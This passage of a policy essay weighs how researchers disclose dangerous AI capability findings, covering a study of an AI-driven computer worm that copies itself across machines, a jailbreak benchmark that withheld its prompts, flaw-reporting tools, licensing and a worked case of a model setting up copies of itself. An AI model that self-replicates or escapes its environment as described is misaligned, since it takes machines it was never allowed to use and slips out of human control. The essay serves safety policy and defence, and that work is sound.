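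Opponents point out that criminals as well as researchers can use a released agent, and that nobody can take it back. Supporters reply that a capable criminal could build the same agent from public tools. That is a good answer for Palisade's study, because its harnesses for the open models were ordinary coding agents, but a poor one for a study whose discovery is the harness itself.

**Withheld software.** In June 2026 a group from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere reported using such a harness in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with planted weaknesses. In seven days it took control of 23 machines on average and installed working copies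 on 20. Earlier evaluations had judged models of this size too weak for such attacks, and the group attributes the difference to its harness.

Guan and colleagues published their results with a general account of the method, but withheld the harness and the code. They plan to release the test environment so that others can try out defences, and to let vetted researchers apply for access to the worm itself. They never built features to hide the worm from defenders because they could demonstrate the threat without them, and leaving such features out takes less work and is safer than guarding them afterwards.

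An industry group called MLCommons divided its material in a similar way in October. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The group published each model's overall grade but kept the prompts and code private, because the prompts could help attackers and developers could train their models on them to score better without becoming safer. It also withheld each model's results for individual types of harm because it could not yet give reliable margins of error, although child-safety experts had said such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation.

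When authors decide for themselves what to withhold, readers cannot tell caution from an attempt to hide weak work. MLCommons answers this by keeping its full evidence for authorised auditors, although the one review of its attacks that it mentions came from a member organisation. Navaie proposes a stricter check. A committee that includes the lead researcher, an unaffiliated safety reviewer and an outside expert would sign a statement covering:

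- who could misuse the material, and how;
- how likely and how harmful the misuse would be;
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk;
- which of four levels of disclosure applies: public, public with redactions, controlled access or delayed release;
- when the committee will reconsider.

A public log would name the committee's members, and anyone could appeal a decision to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision. The scheme has no legal force, so it would depend on journals, funders and laboratories adopting it.

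*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for a law requiring AI companies to give approved government bodies the results of dangerous capability tests, both with and without safeguards. Companies would also have to disclose a minimum amount of information to the public. The proposal covers developers, but a government could extend it to outside testers. Guan and colleagues voluntarily informed their university and several Canadian government bodies before posting their paper.

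With closed models, a contract can require early notice and set much stricter limits on publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible clause that would let the developer block publication of an evaluator's findings, as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the work. Nobody needs a contract to test an open-weight model, so only custom or law could require notice.

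A government that learns of a finding first might suppress it to avoid embarrassment or use it for its own hacking, and a developer might press the researchers to soften it. Researchers can limit these risks by telling several recipients at once and announcing the publication date in advance.

**Licensed testing.** Under a licensing system, researchers would need approval from a regulator or committee to run the most hazardous experiments, such as a self-replication test on connected networks. Guan and colleagues support part of this idea. They recommend that specialists review containment plans separately from the science, and that the plans meet minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the experiment. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes.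 China's new ethics reviews are the closest existing system to licensed testing.

Licences are hard to enforce when anyone can run a downloaded model on a rented computer, and only careful researchers would apply for them. Even careful organisations have accidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, and a containment review might prevent some of them. Licensing could therefore make the experiments themselves safer, but it would do little to keep dangerous knowledge from people who ignore the law.

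**International custody.** A central body could hold the sensitive layers for every country. Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI governance could learn from the scientific board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and from NATO's cyber defence centre. Neither is a close match, because the board does not store dangerous material and the NATO centre serves an alliance that excludes China.

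A custodian would also have to hold what governments are least willing to share. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls some research on dangerous capabilities "an area of mutual interest" but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. The custodian would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. The plan to give vetted scientists the restricted bird flu details failed partly because no agency would run it.

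The body could avoid some of these problems by running tests instead of distributing software. A researcher in any member country would name a downloadable model, the staff would test it at one secure site, and the body would publish the counts. Members would still have to agree on who employs the staff and who may request a test.

### Notice when nobody can repair the model

In software security, people who find a flaw usually wait for a fix before publishing it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains why this works badly for open-weight models. Language models are hard to patch, and people who run them offline may never hear of an update. Even if every honest user updated, a criminal could keep the old version.

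Disclosure before publication therefore has to mean warning the people a copied model might harm, and those whose equipment it might use. For a self-replication finding, the useful recipients are:

- **Hosting firms** that rent out graphics processors, which can look for unexpected transfers of large files and for models that no customer started.
- **Network defenders**, including national computer emergency teams, which can write detection rules and warn hospitals or utilities.
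- **Sites that distribute models**, which can watch for versions that someone has retrained to replicate.
- **The developer**, which cannot change existing copies but can test its next model before releasing it.

Who should receive a finding depends on where the model could run. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. They estimate that small models may be months away from replicating across cheap connected devices such as television boxes. Hosting firms would see little of that activity, so a researcher with such a finding would need to reach device makers and internet providers instead.

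A researcher would now struggle to reach even the obvious recipients. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know what reporting options existed.

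Longpre and colleagues built a free tool that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Its partners include Hugging Face and CERT, a long-established centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The tool accepts reports of hazards that have not yet caused harm, so a replication result would qualify. But the team consulted no Chinese developers, although most of the capable downloadable models are Chinese.

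No repair will end the waiting period, so researchers should set its length in advance. It should last as long as recipients need to prepare, perhaps a few weeks for a hosting firm to add a detection rule. The EU's code of practice limits most delays for closed models to 30 business days, and there seems to be little reason to wait longer for an open model. If recipients say they can do nothing with the warning, there is no reason to wait. Recipients rarely need the harness, since a description of the traces that the copying leaves is more useful for detection and less dangerous if it leaks.

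### A rule for each layer

A simple rule can be applied to each layer separately. Publish the layer if

B > Δp × H

where B is the defensive benefit of publishing it, measured as the harm that publication helps to prevent. Δp is the added probability of a serious misuse, compared with not publishing, and H is the harm that the misuse would do.

The word "added" matters most. If others could soon rebuild a harness, publishing it only gives misusers a short head start. Suppose that while a certain harness is available, there is a 10% chance per year that someone uses it for a serious attack, which would cost $500 million. If T is the number of years others would need to rebuild it, then Δp is about 0.10 × T. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

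| | Others could rebuild it in a week | Others could rebuild it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability of misuse | 0.2% | 10% |
| Expected harm from publishing | $1 million | $50 million |
| Defensive benefit of publishing | $5 million | $20 million |
| Net value of publishing | +$4 million | −$30 million |
| Net value of sharing only with vetted teams | +$3.7 million | +$10 million |

The benefit is larger in the one-year case because defenders would also have to wait a year for an equivalent. The last row assumes that vetted teams provide three-quarters of the benefit and that the chance of a damaging leak is one in ten. Vetting gains nothing if others could rebuild the harness in a week, even before counting the cost of running it. If rebuilding would take a year, vetted sharing is much better than publishing the harness and also better than keeping it secret.

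Publishing one layer changes how much harm the next one adds. Suppose the authors withhold the harness, which others would need a year to rebuild, but publish a method detailed enough to cut that to a month. Releasing the harness later would then add only about $4 million in expected harm, because publishing the method already added the other $46 million. Authors should therefore decide on the layers in the order they plan to release them, counting the expected harm each one adds.

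Nobody can measure these quantities well, and the answer depends heavily on the worst case. If the attack cost $50 billion and the probabilities stayed the same, even the one-week harness would be too dangerous to publish. Faced with this difficulty, Maple and colleagues treated publication as irreversible and judged each item by its worst realistic harm, not its typical harm. That standard is sensible for material that could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon. If researchers applied it to every hacking test, they would publish very little, because someone can imagine a disastrous use for almost any attack software.

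Rebuilding a withheld test harness also takes less time as coding agents improve. A harness that would take a year to reproduce today may take a weekend by the time a committee next meets, so a decision to withhold one needs a review date.

### What websites and conferences allow

Most researchers depend on a few private organisations to publish their work, and these can act without any new law.

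GitHub, the main site for sharing code, expressly allows dual-use security research, including malware and code that exploits flaws, but prohibits using the site to support an attack in progress. It can also restrict material that people are widely abusing. GitHub rewrote these rules in 2021, after researchers protested its removal of code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the dispute also showed that a platform can have an interest in what it takes down. The current rules would normally allow a harness built to test models in a closed environment.

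Hugging Face lets the owner of a model approve each person who wants to download it, so researchers can share a sensitive model with vetted colleagues. The company can also disable downloads itself, as it did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained on posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. But Özcan and colleagues found thousands of models on the site from which users had deliberately removed the safeguards, so removing a model's refusals is evidently not enough to get it taken down.

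arXiv, the preprint server where most AI papers first appear, has moderators who check whether a submission is scholarly and in the right subject area. They do not referee it. Authors can withdraw a paper after it appears, but the earlier version stays public, so a mistake in the method section is permanent. By contrast, bioRxiv, the equivalent server for biology, screens submissions for material that could threaten health or biosecurity. AI preprint servers could copy that check, although their moderators would need expert help to recognise the one dangerous paragraph in a long paper.

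Conferences look at misuse more closely. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work, and Guan and colleagues cite its 2026 guidance as an example of the standards they followed. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors what safeguards they have put in place before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and its reviewers can refer a paper for ethical review. These checks usually come too late to keep anything private, because researchers in the field normally post preprints before peer review is finished, as Guan and colleagues did.

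According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. The same probably applies to harnesses, which are much smaller than models and even easier to copy.

### One case, layer by layer

Suppose a university team tests a downloaded model with 30 billion parameters on machines the team has prepared. The model breaks into the target and sets up a working copy of itself in 20 of 60 runs. The team wrote its own test harness and retrained a second version of the model so that it never refuses. It had no government contract for the work and wants to publish everything.

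The result would be close to Palisade's for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Air and colleagues consider small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Zhou and Freeman found in October that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Both findings can be true because the tasks and harnesses differed, so the university's readers will need to know exactly what its model had to do.

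The table shows who could lawfully stop each layer before it appears, under the rules in force or proposed in early December 2026.

| Layer | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody expressly, though an ethics committee could suspend the project |
| Method | Nobody | A national export authority, if the text contains controlled intrusion technology | The export authority, on the same condition | The ethics committee, through conditions on the project; under the draft catalogue, the commerce ministry |
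| Test software | Probably nobody if the team posts it publicly | A national export authority, if the software is on the control list | The export authority, if the software is on the control list | The ethics committee; under the draft catalogue, the commerce ministry |
| Run records | Nobody | As for the method | As for the method | The authorities, if the records reveal an unfixed flaw in a real product |
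| Modified model | Probably nobody if the team posts it publicly; a new licence rule would face a free-speech challenge | Probably nobody under the AI Act, because the retraining was light | Probably nobody in advance | The ethics committee; under the draft catalogue, the commerce ministry if the model contains listed technology |

In all four places, the team's university could enforce its policies, and a private funder could enforce any conditions the team had accepted. Prosecutors might also act after release, especially in Britain and China, which restrict the supply of hacking tools.

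The developer is missing from the table because a licence that forbade such tests would be hard to enforce.

The law leaves most of the decision to the team, so the team needs a rule for each part of the test. It should publish the headline result after a short notice period. A similar finding has been public since May, so misusers would learn little from the result, and a second confirmed case would help defenders decide how seriously to take the threat. The team should also report how many runs ended in a refusal and give the margin of error, which for 20 of 60 runs is about 23% to 46%. The task design and the rules for counting a success should be published too.

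The harness is the hard layer to decide on. To find out how scarce it is, the team can repeat the test with an ordinary public coding agent. If the success rate stays near a third, the harness adds little and the team can release it. If the rate falls to 5%, the harness provides most of the ability, and others might need months to match it. The team should then share the harness only with vetted researchers and leave its key idea out of the method section.

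Complete records of successful runs would reveal much of how such a harness works. The team could publish the failures and a summary of the successes, and let an independent reviewer check the complete records. If the harness is ordinary, the team can publish all the records after removing any details of unfixed flaws in real products.

Releasing the modified model would be hard to justify. Other versions without refusals are already easy to find, so one more would add little danger, but it would also do little to help defenders. If the team had trained the model to replicate better, releasing it would create a new danger. In that case, the team should keep the weights secure or delete them once reviewers have checked the result.

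American export rules are stricter about sharing a harness privately with colleagues abroad than about posting it for everyone, which makes the cautious choice harder. Guan and colleagues say their access scheme will operate "within applicable legal boundaries". A government that wants researchers to share dangerous software selectively should give them a quick, general permission to do so, because otherwise it gives them a reason to publish everything.

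### Who would be shut out

Organisations that already have lawyers, secure laboratories and contacts in government would find it easiest to get a licence to run dangerous tests. The United States, Britain and China have official or state-backed testing bodies, but most smaller countries do not. If only a few governments issued licences, a researcher in Kenya or Uruguay might need foreign approval to test a model that local hospitals already use.

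Licensing could also silence critics of powerful developers. Regulators would need technical advice, and much of it would come from the companies whose models the applicants want to test. A refusal on safety grounds would be hard to challenge if the reasons were secret. Even today, a developer can discourage unwelcome results by prohibiting benchmarking in a model's licence or terms of use. Under the MLCommons policy, the provider of an open-weight model could decline publication only if such a term existed. None of the eight models had one, but a developer could easily add one to its next model, and a cautious publisher would respect it.

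Strict rules that covered only tests of open models would be unfair in a different way, because they would burden researchers who have no other models to study and leave companies that refuse outside access with less scrutiny. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers removed safeguards by retraining both Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI sold access to retrain. Closed models can therefore have the same weakness, but outsiders usually cannot examine them as thoroughly.

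Vetted access has similar problems on a smaller scale. The university that holds the Toronto group's worm will decide which researchers are qualified. It may trust a well-known American laboratory more readily than an unknown one elsewhere, even if the unknown one protects more vulnerable networks. Guan and colleagues have invited other governments to contact them directly, which helps officials but not independent researchers.

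Supporters of licensing can reply that biology already requires permission for dangerous work, and that a badly contained AI test can harm people who never agreed to the risk. This strongly supports checking the experiment, but gives little reason to choose the experimenters by reputation or nationality. A fairer system would require a license only for tests that connect a capable model to live networks or train it to be more dangerous. It would hold companies and small universities to the same containment standard, decide by a fixed deadline, and explain each decision in writing so that applicants could appeal. Developers could supply technical evidence but would have no vote on tests of their own models.

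Governments could pay for shared secure laboratories for researchers who cannot afford their own, and could accept approvals from each other's review committees. Without these measures, even a neutral standard would leave most dangerous capability tests to the richest countries and the companies that build the models.
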